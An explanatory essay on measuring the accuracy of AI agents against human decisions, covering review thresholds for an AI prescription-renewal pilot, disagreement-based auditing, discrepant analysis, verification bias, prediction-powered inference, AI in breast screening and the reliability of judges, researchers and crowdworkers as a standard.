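If doctors find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. That might be tolerable briefly at Nolla, where doctors keep reviewing the next 400 prescriptions, but it would be a poor basis for stopping review. Even with no serious errors among Doctronic's 1,250 patients, the rate could be as high as about 0.24% of renewals. If Fierce Healthcare is right that physicians will check only a tenth of cases in phase two, they would check renewals for only about 350 patients across both phases, and finding no serious errors would put the upper limit close to 0.9%.

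The state should decide what rate of serious errors it can accept before choosing the number of cases. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases, a company needs 299 cases without one. If one serious error turns up, it needs 473 cases in total. A rule like this would give the company a clear target and make it harder to explain away an error when the deadline for the next phase arrives.

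An overall rate can also hide a problem with one drug. A drug that accounts for one renewal in 500 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in the first 250, so Doctronic could reach phase two without a physician having checked how its AI handles that drug. It would make more sense to loosen review separately for each group of drugs, starting with those where a mistake does little harm. The Office's memorandum is a step toward this, as it says patients on blood thinners should see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year.

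Sampling in phase three will catch few individual mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them. A random 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has about a 22% chance of including at least one serious error. At that rate, it would take about a year of sampling to have a 95% chance of including one. Sampling is more useful for noticing a large change, such as an update that makes the AI approve nearly everything.

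Updates are a problem for any threshold based on a count of cases. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that a company may be able to change a tool substantially after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. If Doctronic tunes its AI to escalate less often, the physicians in phase one will have reviewed a version that patients no longer use. Restarting the count after every small change would be impractical. Doctronic could instead run the new version on the stored cases from phase one and have physicians review every decision that changed. This would work well if the update changed how the AI weighs patients' answers, but changing the questions it asks would require new patients, because the old conversations contain no answers to the new questions.

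## Sending disagreements to human review

Light random checks like those planned in Utah catch few individual mistakes. If each case has a second, independent decision, reviewers can start with cases where the two decisions conflict. Errors are much more common in these cases because at least one decision must be wrong, unless the case has more than one acceptable answer.

Machine learning has used this idea since 1992, when Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee*. Several models learn from the same labelled examples and then predict the labels of new ones. A person labels the examples on which the models disagree most, because those labels improve the models more than labels they all predicted correctly. The method is meant to train models with fewer labels, while a refund shop wants to find mistakes, but both can miss an example that every model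 gets wrong in the same way, because the models agree on it.

The invented table of 10,000 refund requests shows how much disagreement sampling helps.

| | Requests | Agent's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk and agent disagree | 1,100 | 500 | 45.5% |
| Clerk and agent agree | 8,900 | 300 | 3.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 8.0% |

By reviewing the 1,100 disagreements, the supervisor finds 500 of the agent's 800 errors. Reviewing 1,100 requests at random would find about 88. The other 300 are shared errors, so they don't appear among the disagreements. If the shop counted only the errors it found, it would estimate the agent's error rate at 5% instead of 8%.

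The method is cheap only when clerks are already deciding the same requests, as they are in shadow mode. If the shop had to pay clerks to decide 10,000 requests just to find disagreements, it might do better to have the supervisor review more of the agent's decisions directly.

### Estimating the errors that nobody disputed

To estimate the shared errors, the supervisor can also audit a random 500 of the 8,900 agreements. At an error rate of 3.4%, this should turn up about 17 shared errors. Each audited request stands for 17.8 agreements (8,900 / 500), so those 17 errors stand for about 303. The estimate of the agent's total errors is

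total = D + N × (e / n)

where D is the number of errors found among the disagreements, N is the number of agreements, n is the number audited, and e is the number of errors the audit found. Here it is 500 + 8,900 × 17/500, or about 803.

The standard error, with p standing for e/n, is

N × √[(1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error is about 70 errors, so the 95% margin is about 137 either way and the estimated number of errors runs from 666 to 940. The agent's accuracy is therefore between 90.6% and 93.3%. All of this uncertainty comes from the agreements, because the supervisor reviewed every disagreement. The supervisor would have to audit about 900 agreements to reduce the margin to 100.

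This design is very good at finding errors but only moderately good at measuring how common they are. Its 1,600 rulings find 517 errors, while a simple random sample of 1,600 requests would find only 128 but have a slightly smaller margin, about 122. If the shop cared only about the error rate, the best use of 1,600 rulings would be to review about 400 random disagreements and 1,200 random agreements, which would cut the margin to 95. The gain from varying the sampling rate is often modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that using different rates for two groups of items saves at most 12.9% of human reviews, even when a language model predicts human ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

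The shop can work out how many more errors the clerk made than the agent without auditing any agreements. Among the disagreements, the clerk made 700 errors and the agent made 500. Each time they agreed on a wrong answer, both totals rise by one, so the clerk made exactly 200 more errors overall. The shop needs the audit to estimate whether the totals are closer to 700 and 500 or to 1,000 and 800.

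*SynthAVE* (2026), which covers machine-made labels for products in online shops, gives real figures with similar proportions. Checks by language models supported 88.9% of the labels, and an audit put the error rate among those at 2.4%. Among the 11.1% in dispute, the error rate was 66.8%. After an expert corrected the disputed labels, the estimated error rate for the whole set fell from 9.5% to 2.1% (95% interval 1.0% to 3.3%). The calculation assumes that this one expert was always right, which *SynthAVE* lists as its main limitation. The calculation also assumes that the group of labels in which the audit found no errors has none, so the interval is probably too narrow.

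Auditing undisputed cases can also check the reviewers. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of AI clinical decisions, annotators rated the decisions, and 23.0% met a criterion for referral, usually because the annotators differed widely about the potential harm. Senior reviewers also examined a random sample of the rest, and 2.0% of those crossed the threshold for counting as invalid or potentially harmful. Without that sample, about 1.5% of all the decisions would have kept a verdict that a senior reviewer would have changed, and the study could not have estimated that rate.

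### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical laboratories faced this problem in the 1990s, when they began testing for chlamydia by detecting its DNA. The established method, growing the bacteria in a culture, misses some infections, so when the DNA test was positive and the culture negative, the culture result could well be wrong. Researchers therefore ran a third test on the conflicting samples, used the outcome to correct the culture results, and scored the DNA test against the corrected results. This practice is called *discrepant analysis*.

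In the refund shop, the agent matches the clerk's decisions on 89% of requests. The supervisor would rule on the 1,100 disagreements, and the shop would correct the clerk's record wherever the clerk was wrong. The agent would then match the corrected record on 95% of requests, though its true accuracy is 92%. The extra three points come from the 300 shared errors, which would still count as right answers.

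Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, pointed out that this upward bias remains even if the third test is perfect. In a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu argued that the method also breaks the basic rule that a new test must not help determine the standard it is judged against. In discrepant analysis, the new test does help determine the standard, because its result decides which samples get a third test.

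The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies against resolving only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example of 220 people, a new test and an older one agree on 211, but both are wrong on seven of those. Resolving only the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test then appears to detect 45 of 46 people with the condition (98%), when it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%). Like the second physician's review in Utah's pilot, this procedure can raise the score but never lower it.

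Leaving the record uncorrected isn't necessarily better. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) showed that either the raw or the corrected figure can be closer to the truth, depending on how the errors are distributed. In the shop, the true figure is 92%, and the raw 89% and the corrected 95% are equally far from it. The remedy, which the FDA also recommends, is to check a random sample of agreements as well. In a numerical example by Hawkins and colleagues, 800 definitive tests spread over agreements and disagreements measured a new test's detection rate as precisely as about 1,450 on a simple random sample would have.

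Some evaluations still recalculate agreement after further testing of conflicting results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 such results, after which agreement on positive results "improved" to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes the more honest approach of reporting what the investigation of conflicts found while leaving the original scores unchanged.

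The same mistake occurs in tests of AI. In *A Confidence-Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (2025), three experts reviewed 266 text segments on which AI models and human coders had disagreed, and sided with the AI on 87.6%. This is good evidence that the human coders had made more than 200 mistakes. But the paper calls this review a conservative test and uses it to shrink the estimated gap between the AI and the best human coding by 67%. The test wasn't conservative, because the experts did not also review a random sample of the segments on which the AI and the human coders agreed, where any errors they shared would be.

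### Verification bias

Discrepant analysis is a form of *verification bias*, in which a test's result affects whether anyone checks it. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) illustrates the bias with 487 emergency patients with chest pain who took an ultrasound stress test. Doctors sent 62.5% of those who tested positive for a definitive examination of the heart's arteries, but only 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the patients examined, the ultrasound had detected 43 of 58 cases of coronary disease, or 74.1%.

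The correction scales each group up to its full size. Doctors examined 50 of the 80 positive patients and found the disease in 43, which implies about 69 cases in the whole group. They examined 28 of the 407 negative patients and found it in 15, which implies about 218 cases. The ultrasound would then have detected only 69 of 287 cases, or 24.0%.

This calculation is nearly the same as the shop's weighted estimate, but it assumes that doctors chose patients at random within each group. They more likely examined the negative patients who worried them most, in which case 24.0% is too low. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. The shop avoids this problem if it chooses which agreements to audit at random, but not if it audits only those that led to complaints, since customers who wrongly receive a refund seldom complain.

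Even a random audit gives an unstable estimate if it finds very few errors. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes an invented screening programme in which doctors biopsy 40 of 400 patients with normal scans and find five cancers, so each cancer counts as ten in the corrected detection rate. That rate is 57%, but it would have been 69% with three cancers and 49% with seven. If the shop audited only 100 agreements, it would expect to find about three shared errors, and each would count as 89.

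### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Once the agent handles requests alone, the shop could have another AI system check every decision in place of a clerk. That checker will make mistakes too, but the shop can correct for them statistically by comparing it with a small number of human rulings. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between translation systems. For the shop, the estimate would be

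error rate = λF + (E − λf) / n

F is the share of unreviewed decisions that the checker flags as errors. The supervisor reviews n random decisions and finds E errors. The checker flags f of those same n decisions. The number λ sets how heavily the estimate relies on the checker.

Suppose the agent gets 8% of its decisions wrong, and the checker flags 70% of those errors and 5% of the correct decisions. The checker would then flag about 10.2% of all decisions. In a random sample of 500, it would flag about 51, and the supervisor would find about 40 errors. With λ at 0.52, the estimate is 5.3% + 2.7%, or 8.0%, which matches the true error rate. Using the checker's flags alone would give an estimate of 10.2%.

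The share of human reviews saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the machine's and the human's judgments. Here the correlation is 0.58, so the shop can do about a third fewer reviews for the same margin of error, or keep 500 reviews and cut the margin from 2.4 percentage points to 1.9. The saving depends on choosing λ well. At λ = 1, which gives the checker's flags full weight, it is under 6%.

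A poor checker doesn't bias the estimate, but it saves few reviews. With a correlation of 0.3, the saving is only 9%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a standard version of the method gained little because the language model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. A checker from the same model family as the agent may well overlook the agent's mistakes, and so save few reviews. The shop must also not adjust the checker on the 500 rulings it uses to correct the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that such reuse makes the checker look more accurate than it is and the margin of error too small.

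These methods assume the supervisor's rulings are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends its correction for human error to samples drawn at different rates, but the correction requires many more reviews. If the supervisor correctly judges 90% of the agent's right decisions and 90% of its wrong ones, and the agent is right 92% of the time, the formula implies that the shop needs almost three times as many reviews for the same precision. Paying for careful rulings is usually a better use of money than correcting for errors in careless ones. These methods also estimate only a rate, so the shop still won't know which of the unreviewed customers it treated wrongly.

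### How to review a disagreement

A workable procedure for the shop would be:

1. Rank the disagreements by the harm a wrong decision could do. Review all the most serious ones and a random sample of the others.
2. Add a random sample of agreements to the same queue.
3. Give each case to an adjudicator who made neither decision, and have the adjudicator rule on it from the full records before seeing what the clerk or the agent decided.
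4. Show the two decisions in random order and in the same format, without revealing which is the agent's. The adjudicator marks each as acceptable or not, so both can be acceptable and both can be wrong.
5. Record the main cause of any disagreement or error: agent error, human error, unclear policy or missing information.
6. Have a second adjudicator repeat a random share of the cases independently.

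When the shop ranks disagreements by harm, it no longer samples them all at the same rate, so it has to weight the reviewed cases in any estimate. If the supervisor reviews all 200 disagreements over expensive orders and a random 100 of the other 900, each of those 100 counts nine times. If the shop reviewed only the expensive orders, it would learn nothing about the rest.

The size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its importance. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied which of ten aspects of a research paper, such as originality or clarity, a human reviewer should assess after an AI had scored them all. Choosing the aspects with the largest predicted gap between AI and human scores did clearly worse than choosing those where the human's view was both hard to predict from the AI's and relevant to the overall score. The study chose among aspects of a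 single paper, not among papers, and used human scores that a language model had extracted from old reviews, but the same reasoning applies to choosing which cases to review. If the agent always refunds postage and the clerk never does, the supervisor learns nothing new from their hundredth disagreement about it, and the shop should settle the rule once.

Tan and colleagues also recommend that people always judge certain matters, such as ethics and safety, regardless of the selection rule. Their own rule never selected ethics because few of the old reviews discussed it. A shop could likewise review every case involving a suspected injury from a product, even when the clerk and the agent agree.

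Blinding matters because an adjudicator who distrusts software, or defers to it, will favour one side regardless of the facts. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a test of AI systems that edit engineering designs, shows that blinding is feasible. Two experts independently inspected 800 results without knowing which system had produced each one or how the automatic judge had scored it. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.80 before they settled their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. In the shop, the writing style of an explanation could reveal that it came from the agent, so the adjudicator should at first see only the action, such as "refund half the price".

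Without the "both wrong" option, the supervisor would also have to pick a winner on the 100 requests in the table where the clerk and the agent made different mistakes, and the shop would count 100 wrong decisions as correct. The "both acceptable" option keeps the shop from blaming either of them for a legitimate difference. In the study of text coding, genuine differences of interpretation accounted for 37% of the disagreements that remained after the experts' review, and unclear boundaries between text segments accounted for 41%.

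If the shop records the cause of each disagreement, it knows what to fix. If the agent refused the refund for the cracked lamp because it never saw the photograph, the shop should fix the order lookup instead of retraining the agent. If the policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, adding one sentence could prevent dozens of disagreements. When a case has several causes, the adjudicator should choose the one whose repair would most likely have prevented the problem.

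### Breast screening

Breast screening is the best-studied example of sending disagreements to review. In Britain, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where other readers or a panel make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. Because there is a severe shortage of radiologists, hospitals would like to replace one of the two readers with an AI system.

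Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from two London centres, including 45,602 of 50,000 women. They combined the first reader's original decision with either the second reader's or a Google AI system's. Pairs drawn from 22 accredited readers then arbitrated the cases afresh under each centre's usual rules. They counted cancers diagnosed within 39 months, so the total of 723 includes those found between screenings or at the next one.

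| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, of all 723 | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Women without cancer correctly not recalled | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| First and second readings by people | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The overall differences in detection and recall were small enough to be due to chance. The study mainly tested whether the AI arrangement was less than five percentage points worse. That allowance is generous, because five points would mean more than 2,200 unnecessary recalls among healthy women. But the result doesn't depend on it, since the data rule out a fall in detection of more than 0.7 points.

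The AI halved the readings but increased arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. People would still have to read the 8.7% of cases that the AI could not handle, such as those of women with implants, so the overall reduction in readings was 46%. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, but on that assumption the counts in the table imply a fall of about 34%. Either saving is substantial, but the change shifts work to arbitration, which may need different staff.

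The arbitrators overruled 2,307 (74%) of the AI's 3,124 recalls of healthy women. They also overruled its correct recalls in 93 cancer cases. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 appeared before the next screening, and 52 were found at that screening. The trade-off looks good overall, since arbitration removed about 25 false alarms for each cancer it dismissed.

Arbitration looks worse for the cancers that surfaced later, which are the main reason to want an AI reader. Judging by its reported detection rates, the AI recalled about 105 of those 371 women, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of these recalls, or roughly three-quarters. They overruled about the same share of its false alarms, so on these difficult cases they seem to have been no better than chance at telling the AI's correct recalls from its mistakes. Together, a reader and the AI caught about a third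 of these later cancers before arbitration and about 8% after it.

Not all of the 93 were good advice, however. The AI marks suspicious areas with boxes. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked only the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw healthy tissue in the box and dismissed the recall was right about the marked area, even though the woman had cancer. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer along with other places, which may have made the correct box less convincing. Arbitrators could also compare the image with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse.

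The arbitrators knew which opinion was the AI's, because its boxes appeared on the images while the human reader's opinion was on paper. Warren and colleagues note that a clinic would work the same way, so the study measures realistic arbitration. But its results don't show whether arbitrators dismissed the AI's correct recalls because the evidence was weak or because they distrusted the AI. The research staff had already copied the human readers' drawings by hand. For a few hundred cases, they could have shown both opinions as boxes in the same style and compared how often arbitrators overruled each.

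A weaker AI reader leaves more for people to correct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI alone was right on 74.0% of cases and radiologists on 84.5%. A second human reader made the final decision, which was right 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's. The second readers thus reduced the gap from 10.5 percentage points to 4.2.

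Arbitration can't help when neither reader sees anything suspicious. In the London study, the first reader and the AI both cleared about 250 of the 723 women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Some of those cancers were probably invisible or not yet there, but no arbitrator would have looked at the images either way. The researchers know about these women only because they followed everyone for more than three years, including the women the readers agreed about.

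## How reliable the human standard is

An organisation that runs an agent seldom has anything like the London screening study's three years of follow-up, so it often treats a person's decision as the right answer. This can go wrong if people are inconsistent, are consistently wrong, or apply a different standard from the one the organisation has in mind, or if the case has no single right answer. The cause matters because asking more people reduces inconsistency but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

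### Inconsistent decisions

In a *noise audit*, an organisation gives several of its professionals the same cases and measures how much their decisions differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Two underwriters pricing the same policy typically differed by 55% of their average price, for example $8,000 versus $14,000. That was about five times the gap the company's executives had expected.

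An experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann works as a noise audit of judges. They gave 61 American federal judges a file on a car accident in which a passenger had suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-economic harm. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann made eight versions of the file by varying the place of the accident, the state where the court sat, and which party seemed more sympathetic.

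The judges were unanimous on only two of the eight versions. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports how often the judges followed the law on each version. Those rates imply that two judges given the same file would agree about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. The judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult, so their real decisions may be more consistent. Each judge decided only once, so the experiment can't separate lasting differences between judges from day-to-day variation in a single judge's decisions.

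Researchers agree even less about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair. To build a test for AI models, they kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other.

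| Judgments compared | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Final test | 85 | 77% |

Experts' agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals was close to chance, and discussion did not raise agreement overall. It reached 77% only on cases selected for being clear, which were the fifth or so of judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, narrowed further to those with a wide gap in scores.

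The 77% is also an estimate. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair, checked which was higher, and left out ties. Using only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, they got 83%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. If the researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, even a flawless model would match the labels only about 87% of the time.

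Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 32% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would turn out, which doing the research could settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment would resolve that. So a good part of the disagreement was probably avoidable. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the published schedule supports this estimate.

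Agreement was higher when three experts scored 72 research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026). The average correlation between their scores was 0.57, close to the 0.59 among the air traffic instructors. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so on this measure the model agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other.

### Consistently wrong decisions

To tell whether people are wrong, and not just in disagreement, researchers must compare their judgments with something other than human opinion. Bail decisions allow this because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a statistical model on several years of New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear. New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Yet judges released nearly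 half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of the released defendants in this group missed a court date.

If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. This is an example of the *selective labels* problem, in which human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a model recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, the data can't show whether the model was right. The released defendants are a poor guide to the jailed ones, because the judge may have noticed something worrying about those they jailed that isn't in the file.

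Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, and that the courts assign cases to them almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The method works like this:

1. Start with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judges released. Their outcomes are all known.
2. Have the model choose the ten riskiest of them to jail.
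3. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 80.
4. Compare that count with the one for the 80 defendants whom the stricter judges released.

Because the two groups of judges received similar defendants, a lower count in step 3 means that the model chose better than the stricter judges did. The method doesn't require guessing missing outcomes. However, it can test only decisions to jail extra people, not decisions to release people whom even the lenient judges jailed.

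The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model's choices could cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime (the study's shorthand for missed court dates), or cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail. The researchers had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, mainly from released defendants with similar files, so these figures are less reliable than the comparison between lenient and strict judges. Both analyses indicate that seeing and hearing defendants, as well as reading their files, did not improve judges' decisions on average.

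The refund shop also has a selective labels problem. If it pays a refund only after the customer sends the item back, the warehouse can check whether the lamp was cracked. But if the clerk refuses the claim, the customer keeps the lamp and the shop never finds out. A shop that assigns claims to its clerks at random could copy the bail method by starting with the claims its most lenient clerk approved.

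*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes finding cases that experts decide consistently and using their decision where the outcome is missing. This is reasonable for obvious cases. But if every clerk wrongly refuses the same kind of claim, the method will record those refusals as correct.

### A different standard

Some human decisions look like errors because they were made for another purpose. Many New York judges considered the seriousness of the crime and the danger to the public, although the bail law left both out. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the model's gains came with an increase in other kinds of crime, and found that they did not. In other settings, it is harder to tell what people were trying to achieve.

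*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) revisited an experiment in which Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The accused had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Half of the judges read a precedent for upholding the conviction, and half read one for overturning it. In some files the accused regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the court, though neither should affect the legal question.

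Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The model could not process the whole file at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, while the judges could open the full documents.

The contrast was sharpest when the precedent supported the conviction. The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction every time, but the sympathetic defendant's only 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld them 96% and 100% of the time, respectively, and law students in a follow-up experiment 92% and 91%. Each of the judges' percentages is based on about eight people, and three of the 31 judges apparently recorded the opposite of what their written reasons supported. Even so, a gap of 60 percentage points is hard to explain by such mistakes.

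In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-4o leaned towards the precedent but did not reliably follow it. Their regression implies that when the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, the model still upheld it about three-quarters of the time. This was not a legal error, because the precedent was not binding, but Posner and Saran are too generous when they call the model, in the version published in 2026, a competent judge that applies precedent correctly.

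They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. Telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy did not help. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy began to affect its decisions, which they describe as more like a human judge. But they also report that the model became more likely to support the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did.

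### Later tests with newer models

Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes case 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of those runs the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. That count overstates how much the models resemble the students. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 percentage points on average, more than the 21 points between GPT-4o and the judges. The newest models seem unlike either group.

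Unlike GPT-4o, some of the models that could read the whole file responded to sympathy. The difference probably comes from the models themselves. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the relevant details for GPT-4o, but it received those details word for word in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the car accident file to newer models. The table shows how often each decision-maker chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct.

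| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5's score comes from 200 runs on only eight versions of one case, so it shows that the model is very consistent on a narrow question. The judges' 52% depends partly on which versions they received, and weighting the eight versions equally raises it to 61%. GPT-4.1 reached 50% by always choosing the state where both parties lived, whatever the court's own law required. An overall score would not distinguish this fixed habit from guessing.

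### Two readings of the judges' departures

On one reading, the judges made mistakes. Half of them missed the legally correct answer, and in the war crimes case they let a defendant's character affect a question it had no bearing on. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a losing party would have had nothing to appeal against.

On the other reading, the judges were doing their job. *Legal realists* hold that judges depart from formal rules to avoid unjust or harmful results, and many think they should, while *formalists* want judges to apply the rules whatever the result. In the accident case, the judges followed the law about 76% of the time when it gave the passenger full damages, but only about 46% of the time when it imposed the cap (both figures weight the versions equally). One would expect this gap if the judges thought it unfair to leave a badly injured woman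 with a third of her award.

Some of these departures may not have been legal errors. A court in Wyoming had to follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The designers took that to be the state where both parties lived, but the standard lists other connections, including the place of the injury. The judges gave the designers' answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's looser standard. Posner and Saran accept that some judges may simply have used the discretion the standard gave them.

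Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge in the war crimes case. They argue that if it was, the students must also have been better judges than the professionals, which they find implausible. This argument proves less than they claim, because the dispute is about whether experience helps with this particular task. Students could be better at setting aside an irrelevant fact in a one-hour exercise and still be much worse at running a trial, assessing a witness or foreseeing a ruling's consequences.

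Both readings are probably right in part. The judges' reluctance to impose the cap was systematic, which suggests a shared view of what was fair. But a shared view can't explain why judges with the same file also split. The experimenters could have learned more by showing each judge the designers' answer afterwards and asking whether they stood by their own. A judge who said "I misread where she lived" would have made an error, while one who defended the departure would have been applying a different standard. The shop can do the same with a clerk who refunds a customer on day 34 without a valid exception. If she stands by the refund, the shop has to choose between its written policy and her practice before it scores the agent.

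### Cases with no single right answer

The shop may also find that its clerks disagree about when to make an exception, each for a sensible reason. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) presents a test built from such situations. In one example, a disappointed customer has accidentally broken a new product. The warranty excludes such damage, but replacing the product might keep the customer for years. The person or model taking the test must follow the rule, deviate from it, or escalate the decision to a superior.

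The test has 1,200 scenarios in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. Each of 200 basic situations comes in six versions, one plain and five with an added pressure, such as a threat of bad publicity or a bonus for the employee. Seven crowdworkers with work experience decided each scenario, which produced 8,400 decisions. They had the same instructions as the models, except that they answered by pressing a button instead of writing structured text.

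The workers hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.11. Given how common each choice was, two workers with the same scenario would have chosen the same action roughly 45% of the time, compared with about 38% by chance. Kawarada and colleagues see this as proof that the scenarios are real dilemmas, and chose not to use the majority choice as the correct answer.

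The researchers were right about the majority, but low agreement is only partial evidence of a dilemma, because people also disagree when they are hurried or unfamiliar with the work. They removed anyone who failed their attention checks, which rules out the most careless answers. Giving some workers the same scenarios again a few weeks later would have been a better test. If people repeated their earlier choices, the disagreement would reflect settled differences of opinion, and if they didn't, much of it would be noise.

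Even an accurate count of opinions wouldn't settle what an agent should do. A panel of seven may not reflect the majority of all workers. If 60% of all workers would comply and 40% would deviate, about 29% of such panels would have a majority for deviating. The count also leaves out workers' reasons. If four want to obey the rule and three worry about losing the customer, the vote doesn't show that the three are wrong to worry.

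People can also break rules for personal gain, which no employer would want an agent to copy. The workers broke the rule 10.9% of the time without any added pressure, and 20.1% of the time when breaking it would earn them a bonus or a promotion. With the same incentives, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it only 0.6% to 4.0% of the time. Because the test rates models by how closely their mix of choices matches the human one, these models would have scored higher if they had broken the rule for a reward more often.

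The right choice may also depend on who is deciding. Under pressure, GPT-5 escalated between 54% and 72% of the time, far more than people did. An experienced employee who escalated that often would be a nuisance, but a manager may want that from a new agent with no authority to make exceptions, even if most people would have decided for themselves.

Another weakness is that the scoring compares only how often people and the model break the rule overall. A model that breaks it as often as people do, but in different scenarios, gets the same score as one that breaks it in the same scenarios. Organizations should therefore compare the model's decisions with people's case by case, even when there is no single correct answer.

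### Why keep human judgment

Even if people are this unreliable, an organisation has good reasons to keep the human standard, though these reasons don't all support the same use of human decisions.

People sometimes know things that are missing from the record. The physicians who competed with MIRA diverged widely from the hospital's list of home drugs, probably because they knew that other staff normally deal with it. Similarly, a clerk may know that a courier has been breaking lamps all week. If she were scored against the file alone, she would look careless even though she was better informed. But the bail study suggests that such knowledge doesn't always help. The shop can check whether it does by asking clerks to write down any outside fact that decided a case and having a supervisor review a sample.

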